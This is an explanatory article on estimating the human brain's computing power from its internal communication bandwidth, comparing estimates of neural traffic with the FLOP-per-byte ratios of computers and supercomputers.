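# Inferring the Brain's Computing Power from Its Communication Bandwidth

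## The argument and the quantities it relates

The communication method estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain. It takes the rate at which information moves between the brain's parts and estimates how much arithmetic usually accompanies that much traffic in machines that people have built. Carlsmith (2020) named the method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people can do. Two numerical estimates have appeared, and they differ. A comparison with a single graphics processor suggests 10^14 arithmetic operations per second or fewer, while a conversion from a supercomputer benchmark suggests between 10^16 and 3×10^17.

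### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains around 10^11 neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a roughly equal number of other cells. Dendrites branch out from the body of a typical neuron and mostly receive signals. The axon, a single long fibre, carries signals away and splits into many branches near its end. Each branch stops just short of another cell, usually at one of that cell's dendrites, forming a junction called a synapse.

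Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) unequal inside and outside the cell, which produces a small voltage across the membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels along the axon to the ends of its branches, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap to another neuron and raise or lower its voltage. The expected size of this effect, called the synaptic weight, changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, which is one way the brain learns.

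*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, gives the counts that matter most here. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Multiplying the number of neurons by the firing rate gives 10^10 to 10^11 spikes a second in the whole brain. Multiplying the number of synapses by the same rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events (arrivals of a spike at a synapse) a second. The second figure is 1,000 to 10,000 times larger because each spike reaches thousands of synapses, so anyone measuring the brain's traffic has to decide whether to count a message once or once per recipient.

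The brain also uses signals other than spikes. Some chemicals diffuse widely and act on groups of cells, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells send signals too. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that most of these channels carry little information compared with axons and dendrites.

### Arithmetic and the movement of data

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, reaches roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reaches roughly 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

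A processor gets the numbers it does arithmetic on from its own attached memory or from other processors. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes (groups of eight bits) it can exchange with that memory each second, and interconnect bandwidth is the number it can exchange with other processors each second. Carlsmith uses "communication bandwidth" to mean how much information a system can send, how far, and how fast, which covers both of these and their counterparts in the brain.

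Suppose a laptop is adding up a very long column of figures. Its processor can do 10^12 additions a second, and its memory can deliver 10^11 bytes a second (round numbers, chosen for illustration). If each figure occupies eight bytes, memory supplies 1.25×10^10 figures a second. Each figure needs one addition, so the processor is busy for a little over one per cent of the time and spends the rest waiting for data. A processor twice as fast would finish no sooner. Other programs fetch a few numbers and do many calculations with them, so faster memory would not speed them up.

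### The two premises

Carlsmith puts the argument in roughly this form:

1. The brain's communication bandwidth has profile X.
2. If the brain's communication bandwidth has profile X, then Y FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's performance on tasks.

X is a profile rather than a single number because the brain moves far more information between neighbouring cells than from one end to the other, just as a processor exchanges more with its own memory than with other machines. Determining X is a difficult task for neuroscience, but it involves things that researchers can count.

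The second premise links the brain's communication to its computation. Carlsmith thinks this link might hold because of the laptop problem, considered from the designer's side. Arithmetic units sit idle when there is too little communication, and moving data is less useful when there are too few arithmetic units. A designer with a limited budget therefore has reason to stop adding either one once the other becomes the constraint. If similar tradeoffs shaped the brain's evolution, its communication capacity is a clue to its computing capacity. The clue is not conclusive, because no law of physics stops a system from performing an enormous amount of computation on each byte it receives. The "probably" in the second premise has to allow for that possibility.

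### What the FLOP/s figure refers to

Carlsmith doubts that "the amount of computation the brain performs", a natural reading of Y, refers to a single number. His example is the video game *Donkey Kong* running on a MOS 6502, a microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the game the way the chip does depends on whether a copy has to reproduce every transistor, every logic gate, or only the larger units that the gates make up, and nothing about the chip determines which level is the right one. The problem is worse for a brain, which has no design documents and no clean separation between levels.

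Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to perform the same tasks as the brain by any means, and he uses a bridge as an analogy. A builder wants to know whether she has enough bricks to bridge a river, but the only bridge she can study is made of steel. If she can work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, she may conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough. Fewer might do, because nobody has shown that the steel bridge is efficient. Nor is 100,000 the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge, a term whose meaning is unclear here. Similarly, the communication method, if it works, gives an amount of computing power that would be enough, but not necessarily the minimum. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected the gap between the two to be small for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain performs them in a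 nearly optimal way and uses most of its resources on them. Carlsmith reports this view but did not investigate it.

A particular computer with Y FLOP/s might still fail, because Carlsmith's figures assume as much memory and communication as the arithmetic needs, and real machines often have less. He cites Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to hold its synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The communication method starts from the brain's bandwidth but ends with a FLOP/s figure that assumes enough bandwidth, so anyone judging an actual machine has to check its bandwidth separately. The machine would also need the right software, which may be much harder to get than the hardware.

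### Why count messages at all

Estimating the brain's computing power indirectly, from its communication, is attractive because spikes are easier to count than operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes this argument most directly. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer follows links in a large graph. Spikes seem to account for most of the brain's long-distance communication, and their information content is fairly easy to quantify. Counting operations would require knowing how the brain represents its calculations, which nobody knows in any detail.

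Researchers cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they cannot say with confidence what a single neuron does to its inputs in a living animal. They have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Better instruments might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything. The methods found interesting structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information. A way to estimate the brain's computing power without such understanding is therefore appealing.

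AI Impacts also values communication estimates as a relatively independent check on the older ones, but I think they may be less independent than its page suggests.

The usual direct estimate of the brain's computing power and AI Impacts' estimate of its communication both start from the number of synaptic events per second, so an error in the average firing rate would shift both by the same factor. The two methods are independent in their second step. The direct method relies on an estimate of the arithmetic needed to model a synaptic event, while the other relies on the ratio of arithmetic to communication in computers.

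Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, offers a different motive. Communication often limits large computers, and it may limit the brain too. If it does, it matters most to know when machines will match the brain on communication. On that view, comparing their bandwidths is already informative, and converting bandwidth into FLOP/s is optional.

### Moravec's memory-to-speed ratio

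In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already used a ratio found in computers to infer one of the brain's resources from another, but with memory in place of communication. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that computers had kept about the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history. The first electronic machines had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second; medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million of each, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had a trillion. Dividing memory by speed gives a time constant, which is roughly the time a machine takes to run once through its memory. At one megabyte per MIPS (million instructions per second), the time constant is one second.

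Moravec had already estimated the brain's speed from robot vision programs, which needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina seemed to make a million such detections ten times a second, which would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied to get 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. For memory, he assumed 10^14 synapses storing one byte each, or 100 million megabytes, so the brain, too, appeared to have one megabyte per MIPS.

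The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the byte per synapse was a supposition and the retina calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Moravec's explanation of the ratio is more useful. Buyers repeatedly decide whether to spend the next dollar on speed or memory, and their decisions keep the two in proportion. The same reasoning about budgets supports Carlsmith's second premise. The ratio still depends on the job. Moravec listed as exceptions video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have many megabytes for each MIPS.

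Moravec's ratio has also failed to last. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 has 3×10^10 bytes of memory and performs 10^14 FLOP/s, which gives a time constant of about 0.0003 seconds. An instruction and a FLOP are different units, but that hardly explains a change of more than a thousandfold. The ratio's failure does not refute the later argument, because the ratio concerned how much data a memory holds, whereas the communication method concerns how fast data move. But it shows that a regularity among computers can hold for decades and then stop holding.

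### The method's place in Carlsmith's report

The communication method is the last of four in Carlsmith's report and has the shortest discussion. He gives most attention to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model neurons and synapses directly. Multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second by 1 to 100 FLOP per event gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this range plausible for the brain's signalling and learning combined, though he regards learning as a large uncertainty.

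The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already approximate, and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. The results depend heavily on the part and the program chosen. Moravec's figure for the retina leads to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain, while neural networks that predict the retina's spikes lead to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The limit method instead estimates an upper bound. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3×10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP can substitute for each operation.

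Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is also near 10^15, but it covers only the FLOP/s needed to run one particular type of brain model.

The communication estimates contributed little to any of this. Carlsmith had not vetted them and put little weight on them. He included them mostly in the hope that someone else would take the work further, and he thought approaches of this kind might well prove helpful. The brain bandwidth figures in the graphics-processor comparison came from a conversation with Christiano, and the benchmark conversion came from AI Impacts.

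Carlsmith's report informed a well-known forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which used estimates of the brain's computation to ask when training transformative AI might become feasible. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a walk-through of her argument, credits the report with the first step, estimating how much computation a human brain does. Carlsmith describes her work as drawing on brain-related FLOP/s estimates in general, and does not single out the communication ones. Since his conclusions rely mainly on the mechanistic method, any influence the communication estimates had on her forecast through his report must have been slight.

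## How much communication takes place inside a brain

The first premise of the communication method needs a figure for the brain's internal traffic, and that figure depends on what one counts. If a neuron fires once and its axon delivers the spike to 2,000 synapses, the neuron has sent one message but caused 2,000 synaptic events. The message may carry about ten bits if its timing is what matters. To imitate the synaptic events, a computer would have to look up the weight of each synapse, find the receiving cell and adjust that cell's voltage. Assuming one byte for the weight, five to identify one cell among 10^11, one to read the old voltage and one to write the new one, the computer would move 16,000 bytes to reproduce the effects of the ten-bit message.

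The table gives the synaptic events, axon traffic and fetched data for a brain with 10^11 neurons, each of which fires once a second and reaches 1,000 synapses. *Axon traffic* is the information neurons send, counting each spike once no matter how many cells receive it. *Fetched data* are the bytes a computer would move to imitate the synaptic events.

| Quantity | How it arises | Amount per second |
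|---|---|---|
| Axon traffic | 10^11 spikes of 10 bits | about 10^11 bytes |
| Synaptic events | 10^11 spikes with 1,000 arrivals each | 10^14 events |
| Fetched data, arrivals only | 10^14 events at 8 bytes each | about 10^15 bytes |
| Fetched data, every synapse every millisecond | 10^14 synapses, 1,000 steps, 1 byte each | 10^17 bytes |

The last row describes a simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith reports that various experts estimate the computing needs of brain simulations this way by default, though he thinks the updates between spikes are unnecessary in simple models where the synapse's weight is not changing. A simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 updates neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrives. For a whole human brain at one-millisecond steps, the neurons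 alone would still need 10^14 updates a second, about the same as the rate of synaptic events in the table.

The byte counts differ by a factor of a million, though every row describes the same brain. In a living brain, the weight is stored in the synapse where the spike arrives, so it doesn't have to be moved. Fetched data therefore measures the load on a computer with separate memory and arithmetic units, which matters to anyone planning to simulate a brain synapse by synapse. Axon traffic is a better match for the links between computers. If two machines each simulated one hemisphere, a spike would have to cross between them only once, because the receiving machine could look up the targets in its own memory. Synaptic events do happen in the brain, but treating each one as a separate message counts 2,000 copies of the same spike as 2,000 pieces of information.

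### Christiano's estimate of axon traffic

Christiano explained his bandwidth figures to Carlsmith in conversations summarised in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. He assumes that a spike carries information through the moment at which it occurs. If a neuron fires about once a second, and timing matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can fall into any of 1,000 slots. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely slots takes log2(1,000) bits, or almost exactly ten. More generally, a neuron that fires *r* times a second with a timing precision of *t* seconds can send about

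bits per spike = log2(1 / (*r* × *t*)).

If each neuron spikes once a second and each spike carries ten bits, each neuron sends 10 bits/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^12 bits/s, or 1.25×10^11 bytes/s, which is close to Christiano's figure of 10^11 bytes/s for short-distance communication. By "short-distance" he means a range within which each neuron could reach about 10 million others, or one ten-thousandth of the brain's neurons. Christiano derived his figure from estimates of the total length of all axons and dendrites, which the notes do not give.

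The result is close to an upper limit because it assumes that every slot is equally likely and that neurons fire independently. If two neurons always fired together, for example, the second would add no information. This matters little when comparing brains with computers, since the bandwidth on a processor's data sheet is also a maximum that a given program may not reach.

Christiano's figure for long-distance communication, 10^9 bytes/s, is harder to reproduce. He starts from the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres, which contains roughly 10^8 axons. At 10 bits/s each, these axons carry 10^9 bits/s, or 1.25×10^8 bytes/s, so the callosum alone accounts for about an eighth of his figure.

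The rest has to come from long axons that stay within one hemisphere or run elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's notes record only that callosal axons make up a significant fraction of the length of all axons, and that Christiano took the total length into account. One way to reconstruct the missing step is to divide the total length of wiring by the width of the brain, which gives the number of brain-crossing channels it could form, since two five-centimetre axons in a row can take a message across the brain just as one ten-centimetre axon can. Reaching 10^9 bytes/s would require about 8×10^8 such channels, of which the callosum would account for an eighth. That seems possible, but it is a reconstruction, and Christiano offered his figures as bounds he thought likely. The appropriate figure for traffic between the hemispheres alone is 10^8 bytes/s.

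He also expects larger amounts of communication over very short distances, including inside single cells, but gives no number. At that scale, it becomes unclear what would count as communication. He points out that even a multiplication is in some sense mostly communication.

### AI Impacts' count of synaptic events

AI Impacts instead counts deliveries, so that it can compare the brain with supercomputers' TEPS scores. It estimates that the brain has between 1.8×10^14 and 3.2×10^14 synapses and that neurons fire between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. Multiplying the two low values gives 0.18×10^14 deliveries a second, and multiplying the two high values gives 6.4×10^14, about 36 times as many. The firing rate contributes a factor of 20 to that spread, and the number of synapses contributes a factor of less than two.

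Strictly, the calculation needs the average rate at which spikes arrive at *synapses*, but AI Impacts uses the average rate at which *neurons* fire. The two rates differ if neurons that fire often have more or fewer synapses than neurons that fire rarely. For example, if half the neurons fired once a second and had 1,000 outgoing synapses each, while the other half fired once every ten seconds and had 9,000 each, the average neuron would fire 0.55 times a second, but the average synapse would receive only 0.19 spikes a second. Using the neuron rate would then overstate the number of spikes arriving at synapses almost threefold. AI Impacts notes that it assumes the two rates are the same, but doesn't investigate whether they are.

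About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, so an average over neurons mostly reflects these cells. They have much less influence on an average over synapses because they appear to have comparatively few.

AI Impacts regards its result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of neurons and their connections, because the count leaves out anything that moves within a neuron. But if the average firing rate is below the assumed range, the true number of events is lower than estimated.

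### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects axon traffic. All the rows below assume 10^11 neurons.

| Spikes per second | Bits per spike | Where the bits come from | Total, bytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | timing to 1 millisecond | 1.2×10^11 |
| 1 | 20 | timing to 1 microsecond | 2.5×10^11 |
| 1 | 6.6 | timing to 10 milliseconds | 8×10^10 |
| 2 | 9 | timing to 1 millisecond | 2.2×10^11 |
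| 0.1 | 13.3 | timing to 1 millisecond | 1.7×10^10 |
| 1 | 2 | recordings from neurons | 2.5×10^10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | recordings from neurons | 2.5×10^9 |

Timing precision has little effect on the total. Making it a thousand times finer only doubles the total, because each halving of the time slot adds one bit per spike. Firing rate has the largest effect. Lowering it from 2 spikes a second to 0.1 cuts synaptic events by a factor of 20 and axon traffic by a factor of about 13. Axon traffic falls less because a rarer spike could have fallen into more slots and so carries more bits.

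Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information carried by each spike at about 2 bits, and say that this holds for neurons of many species over a wide range of firing rates. Experimenters measure this by showing an animal the same stimulus many times and recording a neuron's response. They count the part of the response that depends on the stimulus as information and the variation between repetitions as noise. The measured value is expected to be lower than Christiano's ten bits, which is what a spike could carry if every millisecond mattered.

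Two bits could still be too low, because the method treats everything unrelated to the stimulus as noise. Zheng and Meister note that apparent noise in a monkey's cortex may be a reliable signal about something the experimenter cannot control, such as an itch on the animal's head. They also report that a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal its preferred feature to within a millisecond, which supports Christiano's choice of precision, at least for the eye.

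Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits/s, the same as Christiano's figure. This agreement is only partly reassuring because the two estimates use different inputs. Christiano multiplies one spike per second by ten bits per spike, while Zheng and Meister multiply "a few spikes per second" by two bits per spike. Combining Christiano's firing rate with Zheng and Meister's information per spike would give only 2 bits/s.

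Their firing rate is probably too high as an average over all neurons. Electrodes tend to find active cells, and according to one estimate Carlsmith cites, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation from the cortex's energy supply, to which Carlsmith gives most weight, gives an average of 0.16 spikes a second, but several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted used averages between 1 and 10. Nobody can record from every neuron at once, so the true average remains unknown, which leaves a large uncertainty in any estimate of this kind.

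Nearly all this evidence also comes from the cortex, which has only about 16 billion neurons. At 10 bits/s each, these neurons would send 2×10^10 bytes/s, so most of Christiano's 10^11 bytes/s depends on assuming the same rate for cells outside the cortex, mainly the granule cells. Overall, axon traffic is probably between a few times 10^9 and 2×10^11 bytes/s, with Christiano's figure near the top.

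### Merkle's estimate from signal distance

An older estimate uses distance instead of bits. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) observed that as a computer's switching elements become faster, smaller and cheaper, getting a signal from one to the next becomes a major difficulty. He proposed treating signal transport as the basic operation and measuring a brain by the total distance its nerve impulses can travel each second.

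Many axons have a fatty insulation called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which then has to recharge like a capacitor. Merkle calculated a capacitance of 9×10^-13 farads for one small gap and the insulated stretch beside it, and an effective voltage of 0.11 volts. The energy stored in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, which comes to 5×10^-15 joules per millimetre. He assumed the brain consumes 25 watts and allowed 10 of them for useful work. Dividing those 10 watts by the energy per millimetre gives at most 2×10^15 millimetres of impulse travel a second.

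To convert distance into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the spacing of synapses along a signal's route. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time, while probably travelling about 100 millimetres. That spacing of one synapse per millimetre gives 2×10^15 synaptic operations a second, about three times the top of AI Impacts' range.

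The conversion is flawed because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, while a spike also reaches all the other synapses on its axon's branches. The brain's volume can be used to estimate the minimum number of synapses per millimetre. If 10^11 neurons shared a 1.5-litre brain equally, and each filled its share entirely with fibre 0.1 square micrometres in cross-section, each would have 15 centimetres of fibre. AI Impacts' synapse count gives the average neuron at least 1,800 outgoing synapses, so there must be at least 12 per millimetre rather than one.

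The distance is much too large. At one spike per neuron per second, 2×10^15 millimetres would allow every spike to travel 20 metres, more than 100 times the 15 centimetres there is room for. Merkle knew he was overestimating, since he had assumed small gaps and ignored some uses of energy, but he thought he was unlikely to be off by more than a factor of ten. He also assumed about ten impulses a second at each synapse. At that rate each spike could travel two metres, which is about 13 times too far and close to the error he was prepared to accept. The firing rate therefore accounts for most of the disagreement again.

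Merkle combined this result with a count of synapses multiplied by their firing rate (10^16 operations a second) and an extrapolation from the retina (10^12 to 10^14). He concluded that the brain's raw computational power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. Unlike Carlsmith's communication method, Merkle's argument does not require him to defend a ratio of arithmetic to communication, but without that ratio his result is in units that are difficult to compare with FLOP/s.

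### Signals other than spikes

All these estimates leave out the brain's channels other than axons. Christiano and AI Impacts both argue that the omission is safe because the brain devotes so much of its energy and volume to axons, which would be strange if something better were available. This shows that axons are worth the energy and volume they use, but not quite that the other channels carry little information. Axons may be worth having for their speed and reach while mechanisms that need less energy and space handle much of the local communication. The physical properties of the other channels are better evidence of how much they carry.

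Chemical messengers that spread through the fluid between cells are slow and imprecise. Neuropeptides, a large family of them, can linger for minutes and affect receptors hundreds of micrometres away. Releasing a single packet at one nerve ending may take about 400 spikes. A generous estimate of how much information neuropeptides could carry treats the brain as about 190 million cubes, each 200 micrometres on a side. It assumes that 100 different peptides vary independently in every cube, that cells can distinguish 32 levels of each, and that every level changes once a minute. The total is about 2×10^8 bytes/s, which is only 0.2 per cent of Christiano's figure for axon traffic and 8 per cent of the lowest figure in the table above.

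A channel can be important even if its bandwidth is low. In zebrafish, astrocytes, a type of glial cell, accumulate evidence that the animal's efforts are failing and then change its behaviour. This change matters a great deal to the fish, but signalling it takes very few bits.

Astrocytes are harder to dismiss than the diffusing chemicals. They can detect activity at individual synapses, their fastest known responses come about 120 milliseconds after the neurons', and a human astrocyte may contact roughly two million synapses. If each of the brain's 17 to 34 billion astrocytes sent one signal a second, timed to the nearest tenth of a second, they would together send around 10^10 bytes/s, a tenth of Christiano's figure. The total could be much larger if many compartments of the same cell signalled separately. Astrocytes are less likely to send that many signals because they use little energy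 (an average non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much as a neuron), but this doesn't rule it out.

Electric fields are easier to dismiss. Active neurons create fields that can shift the voltage of their neighbours, but apparently by less than 0.5 millivolts, and a resting neuron typically needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. The fields also reflect the activity of whole groups of cells and act on whole groups, so they cannot deliver separate messages to separate cells. It is unknown whether they do anything useful in a healthy brain.

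Carlsmith is less sure about electrical synapses, which carry current directly from one neuron to another. They are fast and precise, work in both directions, and transmit voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Chris Eliasmith, one of the experts he consulted, suggested that a simulation could update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each would be updated 1,000 times as often as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second, so even a small number of them could add a lot to the fetched data. They would add less to the information sent, because a smoothly changing voltage is nearly the same from one millisecond to the next.

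The eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit a lot of information without spikes, using a continuously varying voltage. Zheng and Meister report that a single cone, the type used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits/s. The six million cones in one eye can therefore send 1.6×10^9 bits/s together, more than Christiano estimates for the whole corpus callosum. Such cells are exceptional, and their signals travel only a very short distance. The retina sends its output to the rest of the brain through a million axons, which carry 10^8 bits/s at most. Omitting other channels therefore seems safe for long-distance communication but less safe for communication between neighbouring cells, where astrocytes and continuous voltages could both add to the total.

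### The ten bits per second of human behaviour

The New York Times (2024) reported that researchers had estimated "the speed of information flow in the human brain" at 10 bits/s. That figure, from Zheng and Meister, is the rate at which people make choices that affect the outcome of a task, whereas Christiano's estimate of the traffic along axons is 10^12 bits/s.

Zheng and Meister use typing as an example. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits/s. Perception alone can be measured in competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take one in before solving it, or just under 12 bits/s. The other activities in the survey mostly fall between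 5 and 20 bits/s, although reading, speech and object recognition can reach 30 to 50.

These calculations deliberately ignore most of what the body and brain are doing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The signals that position the typist's fingers and keep her upright do not count either.

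Zheng and Meister stress that the senses take in about 10^9 bits/s, 100 million times as much as comes out in behaviour, and that a single cortical neuron may transmit as many bits per second as the whole person. They find little evidence that most of this internal traffic is duplication, with many neurons repeating the same message for safety. In the primate retina, for instance, only one neuron of each type covers any given point of the visual field, with very little overlap. They consider it unexplained why so much activity produces so little output.

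Artificial systems have a similar gap between internal communication and output. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister use as an example, needs 650,000 artificial neurons to assign an image of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 categories, an answer worth 10 bits. Someone who knew only the size of the answer could not tell how much data had passed between those neurons.

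## How much computation engineered machines pair with each byte moved

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying the brain's traffic by a ratio taken from computers. If the right ratio is 10 FLOP per byte and someone uses 100, the estimate is ten times too high. It therefore matters whether computers have a typical ratio.

FLOP per byte is the unit of two quantities. A machine's *compute-to-bandwidth ratio* is its peak FLOP/s divided by the bytes it can move each second. A program's *arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Adding up a column of eight-byte numbers takes one operation per eight bytes, an intensity of 0.125 on any machine. Following links in a graph, which TEPS measures, takes almost no floating-point arithmetic.

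Together, the two quantities set a ceiling on a program's speed:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of the ceiling against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat. For example, a server from the 2000s with two AMD Opteron X2 processors had a peak of 17.6×10^9 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, and its memory delivered 15×10^9 bytes a second, a ratio of about 1.2 FLOP per byte. Multiplying a vector by a matrix that consists mostly of zeros, a common job in physics, has an intensity of about 0.25. Memory therefore limits this program to 3.75×10^9 FLOP/s, about a fifth of the peak. For a program with an intensity of 2, memory could support 30×10^9 FLOP/s, which is more than the processors can perform, so the program runs at the full 17.6×10^9.

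AMD's next model, the X4, had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed and nearly the same memory bandwidth, which raised the ratio to 4.4. The program with an intensity of 0.25 ran almost no faster. The one with an intensity of 2 ran about twice as fast, but memory bandwidth now limited it, and more than half of the X4's arithmetic capacity went unused. A machine's ratio is thus the intensity a program needs to keep the arithmetic units busy. The ratio is evidence about the intensity of real programs only if designers choose it to suit those programs.

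### Rules for balancing a machine

Designers have long looked for a ratio that would suit most jobs. Gene Amdahl, who helped design IBM's mainframes in the 1960s, proposed one byte of memory and one bit per second of input and output for each instruction per second. The memory ratio is the megabyte per MIPS that Moravec later extended to the brain. The input and output ratio is equivalent to eight instructions per byte, but it covers traffic with disks and other devices, not with memory. Amdahl's rule summarised experience with mainframe work, so it may not hold for other work.

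Kung (1986), in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, put a condition in its place. He described a processor by the operations it can do per second (C), the words it can exchange with the outside per second (IO), and the words its local memory holds (M). A word is one number. If a job takes C_comp operations and requires the processor to exchange C_io words, the processor is balanced for that job when arithmetic and exchange take equally long:

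C_comp / C = C_io / IO, or equivalently C / IO = C_comp / C_io.

The left side of the second equation is the machine's ratio and the right side is the job's intensity, both in operations per word. Whether a machine is balanced therefore depends on the job. Kung then asked what happens if engineers speed up the arithmetic but not the exchange. The job's intensity has to rise to match, and engineers usually raise it by enlarging the local memory, so that the processor can use each number several times before discarding it.

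How well this works depends on the job. To multiply two very large matrices, the processor can compute the answer one square block at a time, with √M entries along each side, by fetching √M rows of the first matrix and √M columns of the second. Each number in those rows is multiplied by one number from each of the √M columns, so it is used √M times but fetched only once. With a million words of local memory, the processor does about 1,000 operations for each number it fetches, or 125 per byte if each number occupies eight bytes. Kung and Hong Jia-Wei proved in 1981 that no other way of dividing up the calculation improves on √M by more than a constant factor.

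Multiplying a matrix by a single vector allows almost no reuse. The processor uses each matrix entry for one multiplication and one addition and then no longer needs it, so the intensity is two operations per entry however much memory the processor has. The table gives Kung's results for several jobs.

| Job | Operations per word fetched | Local memory needed if the machine's ratio doubles |
|---|---|---|
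| Multiplying two matrices | grows as √M | 4 times as much |
| Updating a three-dimensional grid | grows as the cube root of M | 8 times as much |
| Sorting, or a fast Fourier transform | grows as log M | the square of the old amount |
| Multiplying a matrix by one vector | constant | no amount is enough |

For sorting, a processor with 1,000 words of memory would need a million words after the first doubling and a trillion after the second. Kung concluded that speeding up arithmetic alone would help little with such jobs.

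These results assume that the data are much larger than the local memory. If a processor can hold a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and multiplies it by one vector after another, only the vectors cross the boundary. Each multiplication then takes two million operations and moves 2,000 words, so the intensity is 1,000 operations per word instead of two. A synapse is closer to this case because it stores its weight where the spike arrives. The amount of arithmetic per word moved therefore depends on the task and on where the data are stored, and neither can be determined from the traffic alone.

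### Supercomputers since the 1990s

Real machines have long varied widely in how much computation they perform per byte moved. In the mid-1990s, McCalpin's *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance* reported that processors were rapidly outpacing memory. The following ratios are calculated from a table that the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) compiled around 2000, which gives memory bandwidths in eight-byte words. The Cray T932, a supercomputer with costly, fast memory, performed 0.16 FLOP per byte. A desktop computer with a 400 MHz Pentium performed 1.3 FLOP per byte. IBM's SP-2, which linked up to 2,048 processors, performed 11 FLOP for each byte it fetched from another processor's memory.

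*Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for ten later machines, and the next table shows eight of them. Lattice QCD uses a four-dimensional grid to simulate the force that binds quarks together, and it needs both fast arithmetic and fast communication. A node is a group of processors that share one connection to the rest of the machine. The speeds appear to be for 64-bit arithmetic.

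| Supercomputer | Year | FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte of interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L | 2004 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| BlueGene/Q | 2012 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Titan | 2012 | 5.8 | 150 |
| Cori | 2016 | 6.8 | 95 |
| Summit | 2018 | 7.8 | 840 |
| Fugaku | 2021 | 3.0 | 44 |
| Perlmutter | 2022 | 6.2 | 194 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 14.2 | 906 |

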